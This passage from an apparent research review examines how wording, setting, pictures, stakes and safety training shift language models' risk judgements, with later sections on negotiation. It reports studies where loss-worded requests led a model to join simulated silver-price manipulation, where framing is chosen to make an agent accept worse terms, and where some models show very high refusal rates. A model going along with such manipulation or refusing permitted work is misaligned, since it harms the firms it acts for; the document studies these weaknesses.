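When the wording changed a model's answer, loss wording usually made the advice more cautious. The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In another 681 groups, the answer went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all the changes. Three people who rated a sample of the answers, without knowing which wording had produced them, also found the advice more directive under loss wording, which would not happen if the model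 were merely reluctant to commit.

How much harm this does depends on how much of the decision is delegated to the model. Suppose the appliance company lets a model approve small investments and tells it to act only when its answer is "yes". Then "uncertain" and "no" have the same effect, so only changes into or out of "yes" matter. The reported counts imply that between 11% and 13% of all groups changed in this way. If the company instead tells the model to pass every "uncertain" case to a manager, changes from "uncertain" to "no" also matter. In the 1,301 groups with that change, about a fifth of the total, a manager would see the case after a gain-worded request, but the model would reject it alone after a loss-worded one.

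A better defence of the models is that the wording may be evidence of what the user wants. In FrameBench, the user is the speaker, and the loss wording covers only the action they are considering. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may well be nervous, and a good adviser might take that as a sign that they don't want to gamble. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and it is much more plausible here than in the settlement memos discussed earlier, where the loss wording covered both options.

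The investor's worry could excuse some of the changed recommendations, but it explains the risk ratings less well, because worry does not make a friend's startup more likely to fail. The models still rated the action as riskier, and the difference was largest for long shots, at 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% compared with 0.11 when it was 80%. Companies face many long shots, such as research projects and entries into new markets. Stating the chances of both success and failure in every prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call probability canonicalization, removed most of the disagreement.

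Loss wording made the FrameBench models more cautious, while it made Chandramouli and Gernand's models gamble. The two results are compatible. In a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, loss wording describes the safe option as a certain loss, which the gamble offers a chance to avoid. FrameBench has no certain loss to avoid, and its unfavourable wording applies only to the action. Psychologists treat these as separate effects and call the FrameBench effect attribute framing.

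Loss wording could keep the appliance company in court, but it could also stop the bread-machine relaunch if a manager reported only the chance of failure. The company therefore can't correct for loss wording by assuming that it always makes a model bolder or always makes it more timid.

### Reasoning models and expected value

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models that answered directly. They left out reasoning models because *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) had found such models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. That earlier study compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States.

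Everyone chose between the same three pairs of options:

| First option | Second option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Ge and colleagues changed the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and turned the gains into losses. They then compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary decision-maker who always chooses the option with the higher expected value.

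The models fell into two groups. For the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with the expected-value maximizer was between 0.86 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5. Conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places, and reasoning models hardly ever did. The correlation for people was 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had picked questions on which people tend to depart from expected value, so this is weak evidence of how well people choose in general.

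Training in mathematics probably caused the split. Ge and colleagues compared several pairs of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each pair consisted of a conversational and a reasoning version of similar size from the same developer. The versions trained in mathematical reasoning were consistently in one group, and those without that training were in the other. Larger models tended to follow expected value more closely, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a fairly small reasoning model, followed it more closely than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

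The study also tested snapshots of one family, Olmo 3, taken during training. The difference was already there after the first stage of further training, in which a model learns from example answers, and later stages didn't change it systematically. The smaller conversational Olmo began as a copy of the reasoning version at that first stage, and its choices then became less consistent. Training can apparently make a model's choices less consistent as well as more, so a company can't assume that an updated model keeps the risk attitude of the old one. However, six of the 20 models are Olmo snapshots, so the study covers fewer than 20 independent models.

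Most models' choices also came closer to expected value when the models had to justify them in one sentence. The choices were often further from it when the prompt asked for a mathematical explanation instead, perhaps because a conversational model produces more text without calculating any better.

### What the frame test measured

Ge and colleagues reported that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, and that people are much less sensitive to it than conversational models. Both findings depend on how they built the loss versions. Their appendix gives the second pair as an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. This is a different decision from the gain version, because a company that wins $3,500 ends up $7,000 richer than one that loses it. The test therefore measures the reflection effect, in which risk preferences change when gains are replaced by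 losses, rather than the effect of describing the same outcomes in different words.

Their formula fits this reading. Let p be the share of runs in which the model picks the first option. Then

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

A model gets the full score of 1 if it picks the first option among gains exactly as often as it rejects it among losses. For an expected-value maximizer this is right. It should gamble for the $5,000, because $4,000 is more than $3,500, and it should accept the certain loss for the same reason. But other decision-makers get surprising scores on this pair:

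| Decision-maker | Choice between gains | Choice between losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
| Cautious with gains, gambles on losses | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | Either | Either | 1 |

The second row is the typical human pattern in prospect theory, and the formula counts it as perfectly consistent, which may be why people scored so well. A manager who steadily avoids risk, as owners may want, gets the lowest possible score. The score for people also uses the share of the whole group that chose each option, so an evenly divided group looks consistent too. The curves that Ge and colleagues fitted suggest that people's choices between stated losses were close to random.

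The score therefore can't show that reasoning models resist rewording. Better evidence is that their choices stay close to expected value. Two accurate memos about the same settlement contain the same amounts and odds, so a model that multiplies them correctly should reach the same answer from both, provided that one option has a higher expected value. If the options tie, as in the disease problem, the calculation favours neither and the wording could still affect the choice. None of Ge and colleagues' pairs is a tie.

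Chandramouli and Gernand used true rewordings but tested no reasoning models, partly because of a result from a test that lacked true rewordings. This leaves a gap in the evidence on how reasoning models respond to true rewordings.

### Stated odds and past outcomes

Ge and colleagues also presented the same options in prompts that listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds, so the model had to work out the odds itself. Executives often get information in this form. A manager at the appliance company is more likely to know how the last 20 product launches went than that a launch has a 33% chance of success.

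Conversational models' choices moved far from expected value when the models were given a list. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their choices little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and most of the open reasoning models a great deal. People's choices, surprisingly, moved closer to expected value.

Some of this may be reasonable. A list of twenty outcomes is too short to show the difference between a 33% and a 34% chance, so a careful reader might choose differently from someone who knows the exact odds. Still, the contrast between GPT-5.1 and the open reasoning models suggests that a model that chooses consistently between neatly stated gambles will not always do so with messier information, even when that information is entirely numerical.

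### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Reasoning models were inconsistent on FrameBench. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, slightly more than the conversational GPT-4.1-mini at 29.2%. Qwen3-VL-235B, which also wrote out its reasoning, had the lowest rate of the seven models, but that was still 21.6%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 63.3%. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their different results must come at least partly from differences between the tests.

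The studies differ partly in what they count. FrameBench counts any move between three categories, and most of the moves are small. If it counted only reversals between "yes" and "no", the rate would be 0.21% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini, and 1.47% for GPT-5. This stricter count gives lower rates, but it doesn't show an advantage for reasoning models.

The more important difference is probably whether the prompt gives enough information to calculate an expected value. Ge and colleagues stated every payoff, and stated or illustrated every probability. A FrameBench prompt gives the chance that the startup will turn out well but not how much the investor would make. Without that figure, training in mathematics helps little, and the model has to rely on an impression, which wording can influence.

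Other results fit this explanation. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models chose between gambles with stated odds, and their choices largely followed expected value. The estimated weight they gave losses relative to gains ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the human figure of 2.25. Payne found that framing effects disappeared even for the conversational GPT-4o when the problem was purely mathematical.

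*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gives less support to the idea that reasoning helps. It compared reasoning models with conversational models from the same developers on 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. For GPT-5.1, it compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning about as well as such a test can. The models answered on scales of 7 or 11 points, and the score was how far an irrelevant change to the prompt moved the answer.

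In all four families, the reasoning model's average shift was slightly larger, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Framing alone produced an average shift of about a third of the length of the scale. This shift appeared in all seven models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which had been very steady in Ge and colleagues' study.

The shift ran in the opposite direction from the usual human one. Kraishan points out that researchers who test only for human-like framing would miss it and might conclude that the model is resistant. Knipper and colleagues had found DeepSeek-R1 more resistant to framing than other models, and both results could be true.

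Kraishan's evidence has weak points, starting with its use of only five framing scenarios. Every model also reversed the human pattern, which is strange because the models first tested on the benchmark had shown the usual one. Kraishan cannot say whether the cause is the newer models, the choice of scenarios or the scoring. The models also reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 used about 118 tokens of reasoning per answer, which is less than a hundred words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. Longer reasoning might have helped, although DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,600 tokens and was no more consistent when it used more.

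The studies suggest that reasoning training makes a model less sensitive to gain and loss wording mainly when the model can turn the decision into a calculation. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. A direct test would add the possible gains and losses in dollars to half of the FrameBench situations and check whether wording then affected reasoning models' choices less on that half.

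The appliance company's settlement memos state every sum and probability. If the guess is right, a reasoning model would probably make the same choice whether a memo was worded in terms of gains or losses, unless the two options were almost equal in value. The sceptic's second premise is strongest for decisions without such numbers, such as whether to close the bread-machine line, and these are unfortunately the more typical executive decisions.

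### Newer models

None of these studies covers the flagship models that the large developers released in the second half of 2026. The newest models on FrameBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed their recommendations in 22.8% and 23.4% of groups, less often than most of the older models. Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's models improved greatly from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5 then did slightly worse. It would be unwise to assume that the latest models still have the problem to the same degree, or that greater ability has removed it.

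In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) describe an autumn 2026 test of Jev, a more specialised product from TypeSafe AI. Jev makes quick decisions for other software and returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. The researchers gave it the disease problem 500 times in each wording. Jev chose the certain program every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording, a gap of only 3 points. In an edited version of the problem, it chose the certain option every time.

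The probabilities behind those choices were much less stable. Loss wording raised the average probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points in the original problem but lowered it by 11 in the edited version. The choice stayed the same only because the certain option usually still had the higher probability. In the original problem, that probability was about 95% under gain wording and about 60% under loss wording.

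A company might well use those probabilities to decide when a person should step in. If it let Jev act alone above 80% and sent everything else to a manager, Jev would decide the gain-worded case, but the loss-worded one would go to the manager.

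## How business settings and irrelevant details change a model's risk-taking

The sceptic's third premise is that unstable judgement carries over from test questions to real business decisions. Researchers can't have a firm make the same acquisition fifty times, but they can give a model the same odds in different scenarios. If the scenario changes how much risk the model takes, its choices in abstract gambles are a poor guide to how it would handle a merger.

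### The same odds in three settings

Payne ran a large experiment of this kind in 2025 with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). In the merger scenario, the model is the chief executive of a technology company and can accept a rival's terms and gain 0.5 points of market share for certain, make a counter-offer with a 50% chance of gaining 1 point, or demand premium terms with a 25% chance of gaining 2 points. Each option has an expected value of 0.5 points. The loss version uses the same numbers for market share the company would avoid losing.

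Scenarios about a career change and a championship game used the same numbers with different units. Each of the five configurations answered every version 25 times. The total was 2,550 decisions, including those for four geopolitical scenarios and a set of purely mathematical problems. The table combines the results of all five configurations.

| Setting | Safest option, gain wording | Safest option, loss wording | Riskiest option, gain wording | Riskiest option, loss wording |
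|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 85.6% |

The merger result is evidence against the simple claim that models take more risks whenever a corporate memo mentions losses. The wording gap averaged about −3 points, and no configuration demanded premium terms. Under loss wording, GPT-4o accepted the terms 20 points more often and Claude with extended reasoning 24 points more often, while the other three configurations accepted them slightly less often. But 20 points is only five answers out of 25, and neither shift is quite statistically significant after a strict correction for running five tests.

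The other two settings produced large gaps in opposite directions. Payne concludes that the language of each setting brings its own habits of judgement. A simpler explanation is that the two versions of each scenario state different facts. In the loss version of the career scenario, the industry is in decline and laying people off, so a guaranteed job in a stable field is attractive, while in the gain version new fields are growing. In the coaching scenario, a coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left ought to gamble.

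In the championship scenario, the all-out attack was a gamble that could not have saved the game. At best, it would have stopped the opponent from scoring two more points, yet GPT-4o described it as the only realistic chance of making a difference. Its answer seems to have depended mostly on the story of a desperate team and little on the payoffs in the prompt.

Comparing the settings under one wording avoids part of this problem. Under gain wording, the odds and numbers were identical in all three settings, but the share of safe choices ranged from 42% to 89%, so the setting clearly mattered. This difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because half a point of market share can be worth millions, while nobody can score half a point in a ball game.

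The models' choices also changed with the language of the prompt, which is harder to justify. Payne gave the models the same border dispute in English and French. When the outcomes were worded as gains, they chose to negotiate, the safest option, in 68% of the English answers and 40% of the French ones. A multinational whose subsidiaries use the same model in different languages might want to check for such differences.

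Calculating expected value did not reliably prevent the effect. The models did the calculation in about 80% of their answers on the career change, more than in any other scenario, and their choices still moved by 46 points. But the options had equal expected value, so the calculation gave no reason to prefer one. In the mathematical problems without a story, GPT-4o and o3 expressed no preference in 396 of 400 answers, and when Payne made them choose, they took the certain option every time. A story apparently adds other reasons for choosing between tied options. Options in a real business decision seldom tie exactly, so the experiment probably overstates how often a story would change the outcome.

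### Newer models in realistic settings

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models than Payne's, in work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Their basic question offered a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of an imaginary currency and a smaller sum for certain. They varied the certain sum to find the amount at which each model stopped gambling, which economists call its certainty equivalent. For a model that follows expected value, this is 10 tokens.

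They then rewrote the question in 37 ways that kept its content, and separately added 31 sentences that should make no difference, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. With the most extreme fifth of the results left out, the certainty equivalent varied by no more than 0.004 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, it varied by about 0.9 tokens.

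Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected value more often. This explanation fits the evidence on reasoning models. If it is right, the models could become less steady when a realistic story gives them reasons to consider more than expected value.

In one such story, the model manages a pension fund for schoolteachers and must choose between a fund with a certain return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious here, though they stayed close to expected value in nearly all the other realistic scenarios. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen scenarios. In one answer on the pension fund, it calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return but turned it down because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them.

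A human trustee might well give the same explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the written explanation may not be what produced the choice, but caution with pensions is hardly a defect. This caution does mean that a company can't predict what a model will do with a pension fund from what it does with tokens.

In scenarios where models were cautious, rewording the prompt barely changed their caution if the prompt stated a definite consequence of the bad outcome, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. When the bad outcome was only a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved the certainty equivalent several times as much. This comparison is only suggestive because it rests on three cases of each kind. The proposed explanation is that a stated consequence gives the model a rule to apply, while a lower number leaves it to decide each time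 how much the shortfall matters.

This is a reason for the kitchen appliance company to put the loan covenant's terms in the memo, so that the model has a limit to apply. If the company writes only that a bad result would weaken the balance sheet, small changes in the text may have more influence.

On this evidence, premise 3 is partly right. The setting still changes the risk-taking of some of the newest models, and the pension fund setting, which is close to executive work, had one of the strongest effects. But much of the change may be good judgement. The sceptic needs cases in which an irrelevant detail changes the decision.

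### Pleasant pictures and risky investments

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on choices between a bond and a stock. Each model completed 100 sessions of six choices. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock had a 75% chance of paying in some sessions and a 25% chance in others. The model didn't know which kind of stock it had, but could learn from the results as the session went on.

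Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as one of a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories it brought to mind. The model was told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. At the end of each round, it estimated the probability that the stock was good.

That estimate implies a choice. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the chance that it pays $10 is

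0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p,

which makes its expected payoff

10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5 dollars.

This is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 0.8. A model that follows expected value should therefore buy the stock only when it is more than 80% sure that the stock is good.

The models bought the stock less than 40% of the time after the most unpleasant pictures and about 52% of the time after the most pleasant ones. Zheng's headline figure, an increase of 16.8 percentage points, comes from a regression in which each step up through ten groups of pictures, ranked by pleasantness, added 1.68 points. There are only nine steps from the lowest group to the highest, so the increase would be about 15 points. Pictures about financial markets had the largest effect, but pictures about sport and weather also had one.

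The models' probability estimates averaged about 50% whatever the picture showed, and stayed close to the correct probability given the payoffs so far.

The picture seems to have influenced the model's choice through the text the model wrote about it. The same picture could prompt a cheerful memory in one session and a neutral one in another, and the more cheerful the memory, the more often the model bought the stock. The memory was still in the conversation when the model chose. Something similar could happen at the appliance company if a manager asks the model for help with a speech celebrating record sales and then, in the same conversation, asks whether to expand the factory.

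Even after Zheng removed the pictures, the models bought the stock much more often than their own probability estimates justified. Telling them to base the choice only on their stated probability did not close this gap either. A risk-seeking attitude could explain a general readiness to buy, but no attitude to risk explains why a photograph should affect the choice. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models, the newest in the study, so it may be weaker still in their successors.

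### Why a reviewer would miss it

A person who reviews a model's recommendation will usually check the forecast. Suppose the appliance company's model gives a new toaster a 60% chance of success and recommends launching it. The finance director checks the market research, agrees with the 60%, and approves the launch. A month later, the model gives a new kettle the same chance of success, with the same costs and possible profits, but recommends dropping it. The finance director agrees with that forecast too.

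As with the two settlement claims, each recommendation looks reasonable on its own, because a 60% chance can justify either answer. If the owners had said that a launch with these payoffs needs at least a 70% chance, the finance director would have immediately spotted the problem with the toaster recommendation.

The model's explanation may not help a reviewer notice the problem. An accurate probability makes the recommendation look careful, and the reviewer has little reason to suspect that a speech about record sales earlier in the conversation affected it. Testing only the accuracy of a model's forecasts would also miss the problem, since the forecasts in Zheng's experiment were good.

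### Steady and shifting biases

A constant bias is much easier to correct than one that changes. The relaunch of the bread machines has an expected value of $5 million. Suppose the owners want to decide by expected value, but a model is always willing to sell the line for as little as $4.5 million instead. The owners can raise the model's minimum price by a ninth, to $5 million, and keep using the model.

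Now suppose the model would sell for $4 million after a gloomy conversation but hold out for $6 million after a cheerful one. Its average price of $5 million is exactly right, so a test that reported only the average would classify the model as risk-neutral. Yet it would accept $4.2 million after the gloomy conversation and refuse $5.8 million after the cheerful one. Raising its price in both cases would correct the first mistake but make the second worse.

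Mikaelson and colleagues therefore report a model's average attitude to risk separately from how much that attitude varies between domains. A firm needs both figures, and it also needs to know what causes the variation. It can allow for a cause that it can measure in advance, such as the size of the stakes. When the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, several of the newest models became more cautious:

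| Model | Expected value given up at $10 | Expected value given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the top of the range, the gamble was an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 would have taken about $7.6 million for certain instead. Caution with large sums is often wise, though nothing in the prompt suggested that the larger loss would hurt anyone. This shift is a practical danger because companies tend to try a model on small decisions first. If the appliance company tests a model on refunds and then lets it negotiate the sale of a factory, the model will be more timid than it was in the test. A firm that measures the model at both scales can correct for the difference.

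A model's risk-taking can also depend on whom it is deciding for. Kimi K3 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a human. Claude Opus 5's valuation fell from 9.1 to 8.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed the same. A company can deal with this by describing the person the model is deciding for in the same way in testing and in use.

Nobody can list every cheerful remark that might precede a decision, so trying to correct for such influences is useless. It is better to start each decision in a new conversation that contains only the relevant documents.

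Some evidence suggests that part of a model's risk attitude carries over between settings. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three different jobs: steering a drone in the wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing a portfolio. For each job, they recorded each model's assessment of the danger and how boldly it acted, to compare boldness at the same level of perceived danger. Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three jobs. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

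This is encouraging, but the ranking of five models, which leaves out the one that didn't fit, shows only which models are more cautious, not by how much. How strongly a model reacted to rising danger also varied from job to job. A company could reasonably use such a ranking to choose between two models, but not to calculate a correction for decisions about its pension fund.

### Caution from safety training

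The training that makes models safe to use may also give them a steady bias towards caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models and then trained some of them further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. This made them more cautious with money, although the examples were not about investing. Across five models, a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its risk-taking.

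The effect was strongest in Mistral 7B, a small open model with little earlier safety training. One task gave it $10 and let it bet any amount, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet has an expected profit of about 16 cents, so betting everything maximizes expected profit. The original model bet $5.65 on average, and the model with all three kinds of training bet $1.05. With $100 available, the original model bet $58.75 on average and the trained model bet nothing.

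Instructions did not undo the change. When both models were told to be risk-loving, the original bet $8.16 of its $10, while the fully trained one bet nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues warn that such caution could lead firms to invest too little. They had models read companies' earnings calls and predict future capital spending. Light training sometimes improved the predictions, but heavy training made them far too low. In the first version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), the average investment score fell from 0.124 to 0.001. Although such a score is consistent, a firm can't correct it, because a model that gives nearly every company a zero no longer distinguishes those about to expand from those about to shrink.

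Underinvestment is also easy to overlook. The appliance company's accounts would show the loss from launching a bad toaster, but not the profit it missed because a cautious model advised against a good one.

The size of the Mistral result probably doesn't carry over to commercial models. The extra training used only 178 examples, and some of them taught the model to refuse requests. Mistral's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, so the training may have damaged it in ways that have little to do with ethics. The other four models showed no such drop.

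Safety training may well make a model cautious, but evidently it doesn't always. GPT-5.6 Sol stays close to expected value in most settings, though its developer has presumably given it far more safety training than Mistral had. Claude Opus 5 is more cautious, and Mikaelson and colleagues found its successor, Opus 5.5, more cautious still, with very high rates of refusal. They worry that models are moving towards two extremes, refusing too much or following expected value whatever the circumstances.

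### Setting a model's attitude to risk

A firm that dislikes a model's attitude to risk can try to change it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared several ways of doing so on small open models, using a questionnaire that financial planners give to clients. Simple instructions had a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 by default, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious. (Higher scores mean more appetite for risk.)

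But telling a model to be cautious leaves the degree of caution open, and owners may want a precise one, such as a willingness to give up 10% of expected value for certainty. Wang and colleagues tried to convey a precise attitude to risk by putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt, but this failed. Training the models further on such choices worked much better. With the more effective of two training methods, the models made the intended choice in 85% to 98% of new gambles.

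On a second questionnaire, the training changed the models' answers about financial risks far more than their answers about health, ethics or social life. Executive decisions often combine financial risks with other kinds. Closing the bread-machine line would put the firm's money, reputation and employees at risk, and a model trained on gambles might be bold about the money but timid about the rest.

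Training can also change a model's attitude to risk by accident. Zheng trained some copies of GPT-4o-mini on favourable invented restaurant reviews and others on unfavourable ones. In the investment task, the first group bought the stock 51% of the time and the second 42%. With invented financial news instead of reviews, the figures were 59% and 34%. If the appliance company trains a model on customer complaints to answer them better, the company should measure the model's attitude to risk again before asking it about the budget.

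## What unstable risk judgement does in a negotiation

In a negotiation, the other side writes part of what the model reads and, unlike the researchers who ran the wording tests, profits from what the model decides. If a framing effect makes a seller's model accept less after one description of the facts than after another, the buyer has an incentive to find that description and keep using it.

Inconsistent risk judgement does more harm in a negotiation because the other side can exploit it. When managers write memos without trying to sway the model, it will sometimes be too timid and sometimes too bold, but a buyer who knows which wording makes it timid can make it too timid every time.

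### Reservation value

A negotiator's reservation value is the worst terms it should accept, given what it gets if there is no deal. Suppose the kitchen appliance company wants to sell a disused factory site. If it doesn't sell, it must wait for the local council to decide whether anyone may build houses there. The site will be worth $10 million with permission and $4 million without it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value of waiting is

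0.5 × $10 million + 0.5 × $4 million = $7 million.

If the owners care only about expected value, the company should accept any offer above $7 million and refuse any below that. A risk-averse seller would accept less, perhaps $6.5 million, and a risk-seeking one would insist on more, perhaps $7.5 million.

A model that moves between these attitudes can lose money either way. When cautious, it might accept $6.6 million, and when bold, it might reject $7.4 million, giving up $400,000 of expected value each time.

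The buyer can try to make the seller cautious without lying. The table shows three accurate descriptions of the site and the reservation value each would produce in someone who fits Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula and takes the odds at face value.

| The buyer's description | Reference point | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $4 million now, and permission could add $6 million | $4 million | $6.73 million |
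| Worth $7 million now, and the decision could add or remove $3 million | $7 million | $6.30 million |
| Worth $10 million, and a refusal would take away $6 million | $10 million | $7.27 million |

The buyer should choose the $7 million description because it makes waiting look like a bet that could win or lose $3 million, and the formula weights a loss more than twice as heavily as an equal gain. A buyer who instead talked about the $6 million the company might lose would push the price up.

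The formula describes students. A reasoning model that calculated the expected value would get $7 million from all three descriptions, but buyers seldom state the odds clearly enough for that calculation.

### When the other side chooses the wording

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) is the closest test of this. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation that drew on chat transcripts from a real court case. In each run, a UBS trader asked the model six times to help push the price of silver in a particular direction. Margolin kept the requests the same but added different sentences to them. The loss wording might add "If it stays up here, we're both underwater", and the gain wording might say that both banks would come out ahead if the price fell. Two other versions also made the model responsible for the loss or the gain.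 The table gives the share of requests in which the model traded the way the UBS trader wanted.

| UBS's wording | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 27% |
| Loss | 25% | 23% |
| Gain | 10% | 20% |
| Loss, with the agent responsible | 33% | 33% |
| Gain, with the agent responsible | 18% | 13% |

Loss wording made Gemma five times as likely to go along, while gain wording alone had no clear effect. None of the wordings made a clear difference with Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, but Margolin ran only five simulations of each version with it, compared with ten for Gemma.

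This is only partly evidence of unstable risk judgement, because the agent was deciding whether to join a market manipulation, not what price to accept. The loss wording also added a claim that the agent was "underwater". In the one market update that Margolin prints in full, this was false because the agent held no silver, and a careful trader would have ignored it. Gemma may simply have treated the claim as true, which is a separate weakness but would harm the bank just as much.

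Margolin also replayed saved decisions to see whether the latest message or the earlier conversation mattered more. With a neutral conversation and a neutral request, the average probability of going along was 18%. Rewording only the latest request raised it to 25–30%, while rewording only the earlier conversation raised it to about 41%. Starting each decision in a new conversation would protect against this, but a negotiator has to remember what both sides have said. A company could instead have one copy of the model negotiate and another, which sees only the proposed terms and the company's own documents, decide whether to accept.

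*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has clearer evidence of a mistake, though the researchers chose the wording. Models bid in auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. The models bid too little, and loss wording made their average shortfall about 29% larger, a change that no attitude to risk can justify. Gain wording had small effects that differed from model to model.

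Stronger models seem to resist cruder manipulation. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market that Microsoft built, agents acting for customers chose between agents acting for restaurants or building contractors. Some restaurants' advertisements warned of food poisoning at their competitors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored such tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models gave more business to sellers who used some form of manipulation. A model can learn to distrust an invented health scare, but that wouldn't help it with the buyer's three descriptions of the factory site, which are all true.

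### Other reasons models get bad terms

Most negotiation experiments have found weaknesses largely unrelated to risk. The best documented is anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls the final result towards it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over 161 items from online classified advertisements, and in some runs told the seller to open with a price above its target.

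In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller was aiming for $2,550 and the buyer for $1,530. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750. High openings raised the agreed price for all four models tested, though by less when the buyer knew about the tactic. In 32 of 50 sampled negotiations between copies of GPT-4o, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening, presumably because it had won a bigger reduction.

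Reasoning helped somewhat. The reasoning model QwQ lost less to a high opening offer than the conversational model it was based on. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o without a warning about the tactic, but resisted it much more when warned. In another apartment negotiation with the same target prices, the seller opened at $2,850. With a warning, GPT-4o paid $2,400 and o1 paid $1,950.

These buyers faced no gamble. They had a target price and no information about what would happen without a deal, so the anchoring results don't show how they would value an uncertain alternative. Anchoring could easily be mistaken for unstable risk judgement, because in both cases an irrelevant change in the text changes the price.

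Models can also be too accommodating. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some runs, the seller received a ranking of the buyer's priorities. A good negotiator would use this to concede terms that mattered little to it in return for terms that mattered more. Instead, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is ideal, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's fall could be chance, but the ranking didn't help it. The sellers' private reasoning showed that they had understood the buyer's priorities, but they made concessions on them without asking for much in return.

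Agreeableness does have some advantages. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which used GPT-4o-mini. In about 120,000 negotiations, agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from them. A company that mainly fears losing a sale might reasonably prefer a warm agent.

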